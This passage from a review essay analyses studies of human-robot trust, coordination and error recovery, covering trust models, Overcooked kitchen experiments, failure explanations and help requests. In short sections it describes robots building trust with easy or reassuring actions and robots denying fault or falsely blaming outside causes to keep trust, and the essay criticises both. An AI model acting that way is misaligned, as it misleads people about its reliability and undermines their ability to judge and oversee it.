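In this model, values affect trust only by influencing what counts as a success. The model has no term for what the person knows about the robot. Two people with the same values, starting trust and step sizes who see the same outcomes will therefore trust the robot equally, even if one can state its exact weights and the other has never thought about them.

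Bhat and colleagues used the model to simulate many combinations of human and robot weights. They found that mismatched values reduced trust in the robot mainly when the task was risky. The example above helps to explain why. Suppose a robot advises the person with a health weight of 0.7 to go in without protection at all 40 sites. If 30% of the sites contain threats, 28 recommendations succeed and her trust ends at 31/45, or about 0.69. If 70% contain threats, only 12 succeed and it ends at 15/45, or about 0.33. A robot that shared her weights and always knew where the threats were would reach 43/45, or about 0.96, in both cases, so the mismatch lowers her trust much less when threats are rare.

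This could also help explain the scouting game, where very little could go wrong. But the simulated people were built to behave as the model assumes, so the finding about risk follows from the researchers' assumptions and still needs to be tested on real people. The 24 students faced a fairly high level of risk, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, but the researchers ran no low-risk version for comparison, so the students' results can't show that risk made the difference.

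The model also penalises good advice that turns out badly. If a robot and a person both give health a weight of 0.95, the robot should advise protection whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%, which in practice means at almost every site. In a town where only 30% of sites have threats, about 28 of 40 recommendations will look like wasted time, and the person's trust will fall to around 0.33. This is why trust stayed low in the simulation with two extremely cautious partners.

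A person who understood the robot might be more forgiving. If she knew that it had recommended protection because the scan showed a 50% chance of a threat, and she would have made the same choice, she might not count an empty building against it. Researchers could represent this with a smaller $v^f$ for failures that the person considers reasonable and a larger one for advice that she knows to be careless. They could also give half of the participants reasons for the advice. A smaller loss of trust after unlucky recommendations in that group would be evidence that understanding contributes something beyond matching values.

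Some robots use models of this kind to build trust deliberately. Bhat, Shi and colleagues describe a robot arm, designed by Min Chen and colleagues, that picks up easy objects to build trust and moves on to harder ones once trust is high. They also describe a method by Zahedi and colleagues in which a robot follows a worse but reassuring plan while trust is low. Once trust is high enough, the robot switches to the best plan, which people would otherwise have distrusted. Building trust this way may improve the team's results, but success with easy objects is weak evidence of how well the robot handles hard ones. A person who knew that the robot was choosing its tasks this way might discount its early successes.

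### Measuring whether trust is deserved

A simple test of calibration is to compare how often people follow good and bad advice. Suppose a robot advises someone at 40 sites, and its advice is right at 30 and wrong at 10. She follows it at 30 sites. If the advice was right at 25 of those, she followed 83% of the good advice and 50% of the bad, a difference of 33 percentage points. If it was right at all 30, the difference is 100 points. Someone who followed the robot at every site would score 0, regardless of how much she trusted it or how good it was.

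The evacuation experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. Everyone followed the robot whether it had performed well or badly, so the difference was zero. The students in the threat search were more discriminating. With a uniform prior, they followed about 70% of the non-learner's recommendations and 89% of the adaptive learner's, and they placed more trust in the robot whose priorities were closer to their own. They had advantages that the evacuees lacked, including a scan of each site, time to think, and feedback after every decision. They received no explanations, so people evidently don't need to be told a robot's aims to notice that its advice doesn't suit them.

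Telling students the robot's weights might still help them choose which advice to reject. Mazzola and colleagues expect mutual understanding to turn blind trust into justified trust, and the threat search could test this by adding a robot that keeps its own weights and discloses them. A student who learned that the robot was slightly less cautious than she was could follow its recommendations to use protection and check its other recommendations against the scan. She might then trust the robot less on average than a student who knew nothing about its weights, even though she was using its advice better.

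## Whether shared understanding improves coordination

Two partners coordinate well when each does the right thing at the right time without blocking or repeating the other's work. A person can know exactly when to rely on a robot and still coordinate badly with it, for example by getting in its way. Shared understanding should help, because someone who can predict a partner doesn't have to wait for it or question it. The experimental evidence is mixed, and in one well-designed study the pairs who could talk to each other scored lowest.

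### How to measure coordination

Most experiments report a task score, such as the number of meals a pair serves in a game. This score depends on the partners' individual skill as well as their coordination. A quick officer and a quick robot searching a warehouse may find many people while ignoring each other, so researchers also record how the partners work together.

| Measure | In the warehouse | What it can miss |
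|---|---|---|
| Task score | People found in an hour | Whether the partners helped each other |
| Idle time | Seconds the robot waits at a closed gate | Two busy partners doing the same job |
| Concurrent motion | Time when both are moving | The same |
| Conflicts and failures | Both searching one room, or blocking a doorway | Partners who avoid conflicts by going slowly |
| Amount of communication | Messages or words per rescue | Whether silence means understanding or giving up |

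### What a correct prediction saves

Suppose the robot sets off for the offices and the officer has to open the way for it. It needs 60 seconds to reach either the yard gate or the corridor shutter, and she needs 60 seconds to open either one. If she knows the robot's priorities, she can start on the right one immediately and the robot won't have to stop. If she takes 20 seconds to ask first, the robot will wait 20 seconds. If she opens the wrong one first, it will wait 60 seconds.

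Let $q$ be the probability that her prediction is right. Acting without asking saves time on average if

$$60(1-q) < 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

She doesn't have to understand the robot perfectly, only well enough that acting without asking is better than stopping to ask. But if the question and answer took 5 seconds, she would need to be about 92% sure before it made sense to skip them. Understanding is therefore most useful where communication is slow or difficult.

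Chen and colleagues describe how shared understanding helps human teams coordinate. Aircrews with shared expectations about their tasks and roles can anticipate when one member will hand over to another, and specialists in trauma teams can coordinate quickly without constant discussion. Discussion also has drawbacks, because members can't all contribute at once, so they forget some ideas while they wait, and they tend to talk about what everyone already knows.

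In some tasks, shared understanding should make little difference. If the robot goes through the yard every morning, the officer can open the gate out of habit. If they meet in a doorway with half a second to choose a side, a rule such as "keep right" will help them more than knowing each other's priorities. And if the robot searches upstairs while she searches downstairs, they have almost nothing to coordinate.

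### Learning each other's jobs

Human teams sometimes cross-train by swapping roles, so that each member learns what the other's job requires. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted the idea for robots in *Human-robot cross-training* (2013), an experiment with 36 people. According to OHS Online's *Human/Robot Cross-Training Touted in MIT Study* (2013), the teams first practised in a virtual environment. In half the teams, the robot learned in the usual way, from positive and negative rewards from the person. In the other half, the partners swapped roles partway through, so the robot could also learn by watching the person do the robot's job. All the teams then did the task in the real world, with each partner in its own role.

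In the cross-trained teams, the person and the robot spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time idle. Nikolaidis and Shah also compared the person's mental model of the task with the robot's and found a closer match after cross-training. People trusted the cross-trained robot more.

This evidence is encouraging, but swapping roles both gave the robot demonstrations, which usually contain more information than rewards, and let the person see the robot attempt her job. The robot may simply have learned more from the demonstrations, without any help from the person's improved understanding. A third group could have settled this by demonstrating the robot's job without watching the robot do theirs.

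### When the person has to adapt

Cross-training teaches a robot how its partner wants to do a task, but the partner's way may not be the best one. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this problem using a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room and must agree which way to turn it. Their experiments on mutual adaptation, published in 2016 and 2017, had 69 and 170 participants, according to the review by Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*. The robot estimates how adaptable its partner is and uses the estimate to decide whether to guide the partner towards a better way of doing the task.

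A simplified version shows how such a robot might decide. Suppose turning the table the robot's way earns 10 points and turning it the person's way earns 6, while each attempt to insist loses 1 point for the time it takes. The robot starts with equal probabilities that she is flexible, with an 80% chance of giving way whenever it insists, or stubborn, with a 10% chance. She therefore has a 45% chance of giving way at the first attempt, so insisting gains 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 points on average, more than the 1 point it loses. If she doesn't give way, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she is flexible to 18%. A second attempt would then gain only about 0.9 points on average, less than the 1 point it loses, so the robot should turn the table her way.

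A robot could do all this without knowing why its partner prefers one direction, and the partner could give way without knowing why the robot persists. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a simultaneous change in the partners' "behavior and/or mental models", so under this definition two partners can co-adapt by changing only their behavior.

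Researchers can also create the disagreement on purpose. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. After they chose which bottle to take first, the researchers set the robot to treat the other as the better choice. This imitates a real situation in which the robot has information its partner lacks, such as that one bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first.

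A robot could explain that instead of pulling in the other direction. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) added speech to the table-carrying robot and compared three versions online. One could give commands ("Let's rotate the table clockwise"), another could describe its state ("I think I know the best way of doing the task"), and the third could only act. Neither sentence gives a reason for turning the table the robot's way, so obeying it would be no better evidence of understanding than following the robot was in the simulated evacuation.

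### A kitchen with two cooks

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested theory of mind and communication together. A person and a simulated robot (the "agent") cooked burgers in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The kitchen was a ring around a central counter, with aisles so narrow that the cooks could block each other. The pair earned 15 to 25 points for each burger and lost 10 for serving the wrong one or missing an order. If they left cooked beef on the heat too long, the pan caught fire, and they couldn't use it until one of them put the fire out.

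The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, on top of a set of fixed rules. It had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps of a 500-step game, the module read the game's history and wrote a short description of the person, such as that she seemed to put the most urgent orders first and liked to prepare bread. The agent used this description to plan its actions and messages, but the module could update it only six times in a game.

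The researchers recruited 80 people at a university and kept the data from 68. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, in which both partners, only the person, only the agent or neither could send messages. People sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons, for instance to say that the team needed lettuce, and the agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words. Everyone played three games with each version of the agent. Participants could tell the two versions apart by colour, but didn't know which one had theory of mind.

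| Who could send messages | Players | Average best score, agent without theory of mind | Average best score, agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Zhang and colleagues found that communication significantly affected the scores but theory of mind did not. Pairs that did not communicate scored highest, beating pairs in which both partners could write by about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. Pairs in which both partners could write also had 0.77 more failures on average than pairs in which only the person could.

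These scores come from each player's best of three games with each agent. Zhang and colleagues chose the best game to reduce the influence of unusually bad games played while people were still learning. But poor coordination would show in the bad games. A player who scored 180, 175 and 170 has the same best score as one who scored 180, 120 and 90. For a rescue team, the average or worst score would be more informative.

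### What theory of mind changed

The agent with theory of mind did about 2 percentage points more of the work than the agent without it. Zhang and colleagues also report that players understood this agent better, though only very slightly, and felt better understood by it. The effect on feeling understood is less consistent than the paper suggests. The appendix shows that in the group where only the person could write, players rated the statement that the agent understood them lower with theory of mind, at an average of 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, than without it, at 4.00. Across all four groups combined, the average ratings differ by less than 0.1.

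The paper also concludes that theory of mind made the game seem easier to people who could send messages, but their average ratings in the appendix suggest the opposite. Theory of mind therefore had a weak and uneven effect on how people saw the agent. A better experience without a better result would not be unusual. The students in the threat search also preferred the robot that adopted their priorities, but they performed no better with it.

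When Zhang and colleagues asked players how they could tell that an agent understood them, most mentioned its actions, such as taking on tasks they weren't already doing. To understand the agent, some players looked for regular patterns, such as one action always following another. Others looked for a division of labour, for example that the agent was cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce. Looking for a division of labour should help more than looking for patterns when a new kind of order arrives.

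### Why the silent pairs did better

Time pressure is the most obvious explanation. Players moved with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message, and many said this added to their workload. In the scouting game, players who read full explanations could take longer, but the kitchen game ended after 500 steps, so time spent on messages left less time for cooking.

But people can't have lost much time writing, because the vast majority sent less than one message per game on average. When only the person could write, there was also nothing to read, so those games should have been nearly identical to the silent ones. Yet their average score was about 7 points lower. The unused buttons may have distracted people, but with 17 or 18 players in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Judging from the spread of the scores, even the 15-point gap is close to what chance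 could produce.

Reading messages may have lowered players' scores more than writing them. The groups that received messages from the agent averaged about 167 points, and the other two averaged about 176. Most players said they found it hard to pay attention to the messages and watched what the agent did instead. Those who read them said the messages helped them avoid tasks the agent was already handling, but this benefit may not have made up for the interruption.

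The agent's quality is another possible cause. Some players noticed that its words didn't match its actions, and a false "I will cook the beef" is worse than silence if it leads the other player to leave the beef to the agent. Players also reported clear mistakes in its strategy, such as not serving the most urgent orders first. Its theory of mind may not have been very useful either. Before the main experiment, the versions with and without theory of mind each played ten games with a rule-based partner, averaging 136 and 115.5 points respectively. Individual scores varied so much that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, though Zhang and colleagues treat the result as conclusive.

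The partners also had little to tell each other, because both could see every ingredient and order in the kitchen and each other's movements. A message could add only what the sender intended to do next, and a cook walking towards the lettuce already shows part of that. Messages might have been worth the interruption if a wall had hidden half of the kitchen.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every group had the same clock, kitchen and agents. One test would be to stop the clock whenever a partner sends a message. If silent pairs still did better, time pressure wouldn't be the main cause. Another would be to take the messages directly from the agent's plan, as the scouts do, so that they were always true. For now, the result is good evidence against adding a chat window to a fast task where everything is visible, but it does little to show that communication harms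 coordination in general.

### Faster agents that model their partner

Language models often respond too slowly when two partners act at the same time. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes this delay as an obstacle to real collaboration, where partners rarely take turns. One solution draws on the psychological theory that people think in both a fast, automatic way and a slow, deliberate one. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, built an agent based on this theory. A small language model chooses the next action, while a larger one infers in the background what the human partner knows about the game, how she likes to work and what she intends to do.

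The researchers tested DPMT in another version of the Overcooked kitchen, where the partners couldn't communicate. In the first experiment, a human player followed a fixed strategy for five games on each of three maps. They compared DPMT with other agents, including HLAgent, an earlier language-model agent, and a version of DPMT without its model of the partner.

| Agent | Ring map | Bottleneck map | Quick map |
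|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| DPMT without a model of the partner | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

Without its model of the partner, DPMT lost most of its points. It repeated work, blocked the way and let food burn. But this comparison exaggerates the value of understanding the partner. HLAgent did far better than the stripped-down DPMT, also without that partner model, so a reasonable agent can play adequately without it. DPMT's small model seems to depend on the larger model's output and is badly equipped for the game without it.

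The comparison with HLAgent is fairer, but the two agents also differ in other ways. DPMT's lead was largest on the Bottleneck map, where a narrow passage makes it especially useful to know where the other cook is going. The paper reports no significance tests, and with five games per map, the leads on the other two maps could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 30 people using their own strategies played with all of the agents. DPMT again had the highest average scores. People also gave it about 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire about how skilled it was, how smoothly they worked together and how well it understood them, compared with about 3 for HLAgent. The study measured performance and people's impressions, but not whether DPMT's conclusions about its partners were correct or whether the partners could predict what DPMT would do.

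The paper cites Zhang and colleagues as showing that communication improves teamwork, but they found the reverse. The two studies do differ on theory of mind, since Zhang and colleagues found that it had no significant benefit even among pairs that did not communicate. One reason may be that their agent's fixed rules already let it cook sensibly, so a description of its partner was less useful.

### Seeing the same puzzle

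In the kitchen, both partners always had the same view. Poelitz and colleagues varied this in a puzzle task that 40 people did with the language model GPT-4.1. One partner, the Helper, saw a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had to rebuild it from 24 pieces, many of them similar. They communicated only by typing. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress. Each pair did one practice puzzle and then four more, all using the same four pieces in different arrangements.

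This benchmark measures performance by whether the pair gets the pattern exactly right, and uses what the partners write to identify signs of understanding. Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without one. Neither group became more accurate from one puzzle to the next, even though the puzzles used the same pieces and partners could have built on what they had already established.

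Two people who repeat a task like this usually develop short names for the pieces, such as "the spiral", to replace long descriptions. The human Helpers used fewer words over time when they had a shared view, but GPT-4.1 in the same role didn't. It kept writing out phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after the piece was familiar. In some pairs where the model was the Worker, it mentioned the code numbers its software used for the pieces, and people began to use those numbers too. Copying a partner's terms is no better evidence of a shared plan in people than in models.

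Pairs without a shared view made more mistakes than pairs with one, but the amount of text they wrote didn't differ significantly. In earlier studies of two people, partners who couldn't see the work had talked more to make up for it. Counting only words would have missed the difference in coordination here, so a low message count is a sign of good coordination only if the work also goes well.

Compared with those of the kitchen experiment, these results suggest that partners need access to the same information more than they need extra messages. For the fire officer, a live map of the robot's position and route may be more useful than a stream of messages describing them. But she still couldn't tell from the map what the robot would do if its route were blocked.

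### Thinking alike

Some coordination depends on two partners making similar judgements without consulting each other. In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) propose an index of this "tacit understanding". They asked 241 people and 200 simulated characters, each with an invented life history and run by a language model, to place ideas on a scale, such as "beach" between "calm" and "crowded". If the person puts it at 0.8 and the character at 0.5, their similarity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The index is the average similarity over six such questions.

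The researchers expected the similarity index to be higher when a person and a character had similar personalities. It averaged 0.667 for the closest match in personality and 0.651 for characters in general, a statistically significant but small difference. The index is hard to interpret because two partners who placed every idea at random along the scale would also average 0.667. A character that knew nothing about the person would still score at least 0.5 if it always chose the middle.

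The index measures agreement, not mutual understanding or performance. The people and the characters had no joint task, so the study can't show whether a high index would help them coordinate. Researchers could test this by having the same pairs play a game afterwards in which they have to choose the same meeting place without talking.

The review by Kumar and colleagues covers research on people and machines that learn from each other over time. Both partners adapt in about 84% of the studies. The review found that researchers use terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently. Many of the experiments it lists are small, several with 10 participants or fewer. The review groups the studies by task and by the concepts they draw on, including trust, mental models and performance, but doesn't combine their results to estimate how much mutual adaptation helps.

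Such an estimate would be weak evidence about mutual understanding unless the studies also measured that understanding, because a pair can get faster just by learning each other's habits.

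## Whether shared understanding helps people and robots recover from errors

Even a well-coordinated person and robot will make mistakes. They then have to resume the task, and the person has to decide how much to rely on the robot afterwards. Shared understanding should help with both, because someone who knows what went wrong can fix it and judge whether it will happen again. Experiments give fairly good evidence that the right explanation or request helps people solve a robot's problem. The evidence that a robot can restore trust by talking is weaker, and sometimes people should continue to trust the robot less after an error.

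### One wrong turn, four possible errors

Suppose the warehouse robot enters the corridor with the sagging ceiling when the fire officer wanted it to take the yard. At least four different errors could produce this:

| What went wrong | Example | What would reveal it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's action | It set off for the yard, but a wheel locked and swung it into the corridor | The route it intended, shown beside the route it took | Someone frees the wheel |
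| The robot's perception | Its camera missed the sagging ceiling | The damage it expects in the corridor | She tells it about the ceiling |
| The robot's estimate of her values | It thinks her safety weight is 0.3, not 0.7 | Its current estimate | She rejects the route or states her priority |
| Her picture of the robot | She thinks it can cross the flooded yard, but it can't | Her order to take the yard, which the robot can't follow | The robot tells her about the limit |

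All four errors look the same from the outside. The officer is best placed to notice the middle two, because she knows about the ceiling and her own priorities, but only the robot can detect the last one.

A person who misdiagnoses a robot's error will correct the wrong thing. Suppose the robot has her safety weight right, at 0.7, but missed the sagging ceiling and puts the corridor's expected damage at 2 instead of 6. The corridor then scores 2.0 and the yard 3.1, where lower is better. If she assumes that the robot puts too much weight on speed and raises its safety weight to 0.8, the yard's score improves only to 2.4, and the robot stays in the corridor. At 0.9 the yard scores 1.7 and the robot turns back. But its damage estimate still doesn't account for the ceiling, and the higher safety weight will now cause needless detours in other buildings. If the robot had shown her its damage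 estimate, she could have corrected the error with one message about the ceiling.

What people need to know also depends on how much the robot does by itself. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed a human-robot system over two years and found that the factors disrupting common ground changed with the robot's autonomy. In the warehouse, for example, an officer who steers the robot by remote control knows why it turned left but may not know what is beside it. If the robot chooses its own route, she may see its surroundings perfectly but not know why it turned. A display that meets her needs could therefore become inadequate after a software update gives the robot more autonomy. However, an observational study can't establish that autonomy alone changed the factors disrupting common ground, since people also gain experience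 over two years.

### Explaining a failure to someone who isn't an engineer

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation must contain for an ordinary user to help. In their simulation, a Fetch robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons. The simplest explanation named only the action that failed: "Robot could not find the object." Another added the context that the object was hidden from view. Two more also mentioned the last successful step, scanning the nearby objects.

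The researchers recruited 80 people online. In the first round, participants saw six failures without explanations and had to identify the cause and a solution for each. The researchers excluded 10 people who made no mistakes in this round, assuming they weren't novices. In the second round, each person did the same task for twelve more failures, with one of the four kinds of explanation or none.

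People who learned the context improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who learned only which action had failed or got no explanation. Context combined with the last successful step worked best. It was especially useful for faults inside the robot, such as a controller error, which people can't see by looking at the kitchen. Being told only which action failed gives people little more information than they could get by watching the robot.

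Someone who has just read that the object is hidden from view can easily identify the cause of the error. Finding the solution is a better test, and the benefit there was less certain. Explanations with context did significantly better than no explanation, but the overall effect of context on solutions was not statistically significant. Participants also only had to name a remedy on a screen, not carry it out.

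Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write explanations from data on the robot's state. It learned from failures in the kitchen and was right about 82% of the time in an office it had never encountered. In a second experiment, with 41 people, its explanations helped about as much as scripted ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The researchers had also picked the best of ten trained versions by testing them on the same office scenes that participants later saw, so the result looks better than it would in a new building.

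Robots can now generate explanations for a wider range of failures, but they still get many wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies the idea of correcting a person's model to robots that help with daily living. In its tests, the system was always right about why the robot couldn't locate an object. It was right 79% of the time about errors in the robot's symbolic description of the situation, such as whether a drawer is open, and 78% of its recovery suggestions were correct. No users have tried it yet. A person who trusts the system would also follow the wrong suggestions, about one in five, so a user study should measure the harm from these as well as the benefit of the correct ones.

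### Asking for help in terms the helper can use

Sometimes a robot knows what would solve its problem and only needs someone to do it. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) built a team of robots that assemble a small IKEA table and ask a person for help when they get stuck. The 48-step plan takes about ten minutes if nothing fails, but in the experiments there was a failure roughly every two minutes.

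Before each step, the system checks that the necessary conditions hold, for instance that a robot is holding a table leg before it tries to screw it in. Afterwards it checks that the step had its intended effect. If a condition fails, the system works out which human action would fix it, asks for that action, and waits up to 60 seconds. Cameras track every part and robot, so errors rarely come from perception. These checks are good at catching failed actions, but they would not detect that a robot had chosen the corridor because it misjudged the officer's priorities, since every step of that journey would go as planned.

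The difficult part is the wording. The simplest request is "Help me", which leaves the person to work out the problem. A better method looks for the words that best describe the desired action. But this favours short phrases, so a robot that needs one particular white leg will ask for "the white leg" even if there are two. The most advanced method in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* also models how a listener would interpret the request. In simplified form, it chooses the words $\Lambda$ that maximise

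$$P(a^* \mid \Lambda) = \frac{f(\Lambda, a^*)}{\sum_a f(\Lambda, a)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the robot is requesting, $f$ measures how well the words fit an action, and the sum covers every action the listener might take. Suppose one white leg is on a black table, another is on the floor, and there is also a black leg. The robot needs the white leg on the table. "Hand me the white leg" might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 for the three legs, in that order, so the listener has only a 49% chance of bringing the right one. "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" might score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. This request fits the desired action slightly less well but raises the chance of success to 84%.

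Tellex and colleagues evaluated the method online and with people helping real robots, and reported that the requests it generated led to more effective help than fixed requests. However, the method does not account for differences between listeners. If the robot asks for "the LiDAR" (a laser sensor), some helpers will fetch it, but others won't know what it looks like.

Twelve years later, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, measured how much this matters. In their online game, 62 people wrote help requests on behalf of a robot and 178 others tried to act on them. The helpers had to steer a robot, connect two of its parts, fetch an object, or find a room and make a repair there. "Expert" helpers could see information that "novices" couldn't, such as part labels or the meaning of the control keys. Helpers couldn't ask questions, so they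 had to rely on the initial request.

On the 321 requests with results from both an expert and a novice, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%, even though the people who wrote the requests knew what information a helper might lack. The gap was significant in most of the statistical checks, but not in a comparison of each helper's overall success rate. Novices also found the work significantly more demanding.

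The effect of the wording was clearest when helpers had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak":

| How the request identified the parts | Requests | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour or shape | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

Adding a description seems to help novices greatly without hurting experts. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so people who described the parts may also have written clearer requests in other ways. But the pattern has an obvious explanation, since nobody can find an unlabelled Vornak by name. When helpers had to fetch an object, the gap was smaller and not significant. Novices could learn the names of rooms by entering them. A robot with time for only one sentence should therefore tell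 the helper something they can't find out alone.

Requests written by language models didn't close the gap between experts and novices either. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 24 requests, and gave them to 70 people. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. Ekpo and colleagues point out that novices did better with the models' requests than with human ones in all four tasks, but that comparison uses every human request. On the 321 human requests that both experts and novices tried, novices did slightly better than with the models' requests, so the models' advantage is doubtful.

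The same data give a rough idea of what a robot would gain by knowing whom it is talking to. The researchers adapted two of the older methods to choose one of the human requests for each of eight scenes. Requests chosen without a model of the listener worked for experts in seven scenes and for novices in two. Requests chosen with a general model of listeners worked for each group in five. With equal numbers of experts and novices, the success rates would be 56% and 63%. A robot that could tell the groups apart, and used the first method for experts and the second for novices, would reach 75%. No robot in the study did this, and eight scenes are far too few for these figures to be reliable. Still, this is one of the few results to suggest that it helps for the robot to understand the person, as well as for the person to understand the robot.

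People can understand a robot's request and still refuse it. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that negotiates with a person over who does what. It failed in 4 of 18 real-world trials, mainly because it couldn't get people to help. One trial ended when the person had rejected its request and its next proposals twice in a row. In another, a user wanted the robot to do something it couldn't, and refused to do it herself even after the robot explained this. Better wording won't solve that, though a robot that knew how busy she was might have asked someone else.

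### Repairing trust

Researchers who study trust repair mostly measure whether people's trust returns, which doesn't show whether the robot has become safer to rely on. For example, an officer might free a robot's wheel but never send it into a building again, or she might accept its apology and send it back in with the wheel still loose.

Robots can recover part of the trust they lose through an error by apologising. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot succeeded at a task, failed at it, and then apologised with a sad face. After the apology, people regained 44% of their lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Their opinion of its communication improved more than their opinion of its competence, which seems right, since a sad face is not evidence that the robot will do better next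 time. The experiment compared the same people before and after the apology, so time alone may explain some of the recovery.

Explanations can restore more trust if they include a remedy. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates how likely it is to change after each message. After a failed delivery, a long explanation was the most likely to restore trust, which the paper attributes partly to its details about the steps to fix the problem. Denying responsibility was best at preventing a loss of trust. People with high trust kept it 88% of the time after a denial, but people with low trust never regained it.

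Denial succeeds at preserving trust even when it misleads people, so a message shouldn't be judged by the trust it preserves. If the robot was at fault, a denial gives people a false picture of what happened, and the paper advises against using it that way. Denial also probably becomes less effective with repeated use. If the 88% held every time, about 68% of trusting people would still trust the robot after three denied failures, but studies of repeated errors suggest that this is too optimistic. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises over several violations of trust, and that none of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cautions that the robot kept making errors, so people may not have had time to recover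 from one before the next.

According to the review of earlier work in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. An officer who hears "I will check every ceiling from now on" forms a new and specific expectation, which the next unchecked ceiling violates. A robot should make such a promise only if its software has changed.

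The cause a robot gives for its failure also affects how well trust recovers. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. Suppose the warehouse robot took the corridor because it puts speed first. If it were honest, it would tell the officer that it saw the danger and went anyway, which might repair her trust less than falsely blaming a slippery floor. If engineers trained robots to say whatever restores trust, the robots would learn to blame external causes even when those causes weren't the real ones.

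After a robot apologizes for an error or explains it, it would be better to test whether people rely on the robot in the right situations than to measure their average trust. For example, if smoke on the camera caused the failure, an apology might make an officer more willing to use the robot in both smoky and clear rooms, while an explanation of the cause should restore her trust only in clear ones.

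Shared understanding does not work well as a substitute for fixing the fault. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust.

### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

Engineers often make robots nod, gesture and look people in the eye to put them at ease. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one such robot, the humanoid Pepper, makes errors. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper. With half of them, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while they spoke; with the other half, it spoke the same words without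 moving. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

Each session had three interactions. In each, the man chatted with Pepper for four minutes, chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised his ranking, which he could then change. In the first two interactions, Pepper's arguments made sense. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad logic. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust and counted how often the men adopted Pepper's suggestions.

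Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply. Much of this was sensible, because people should take less advice from an adviser whose reasons have stopped making sense. The drop in influence doesn't by itself show that the men overreacted.

The evidence that expressiveness made errors more damaging to trust is less clear than the title of Drexel's account suggests. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that errors can harm trust disproportionately when a robot is designed to be expressive. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who include the study's lead author, write in a popular article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, that errors reduced trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive. They emphasise instead that errors by the expressive Pepper increased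 activity in areas of the men's brains involved in reasoning about other people's intentions. Men with more oxytocin during these errors also trusted the robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers had expected the opposite, because oxytocin is associated with bonding, and suggest that here it is a sign of wariness.

One of the researchers, quoted by Drexel University, called the analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence exploratory. It rests on correlations among about 25 men. The errors also came last in a long session, when the men may already have been tired of Pepper. Further analyses with the order varied pointed weakly in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge in DT Next that they tested only young men and one model of robot. They haven't yet tested whether Pepper could recover trust by admitting its errors or apologising.

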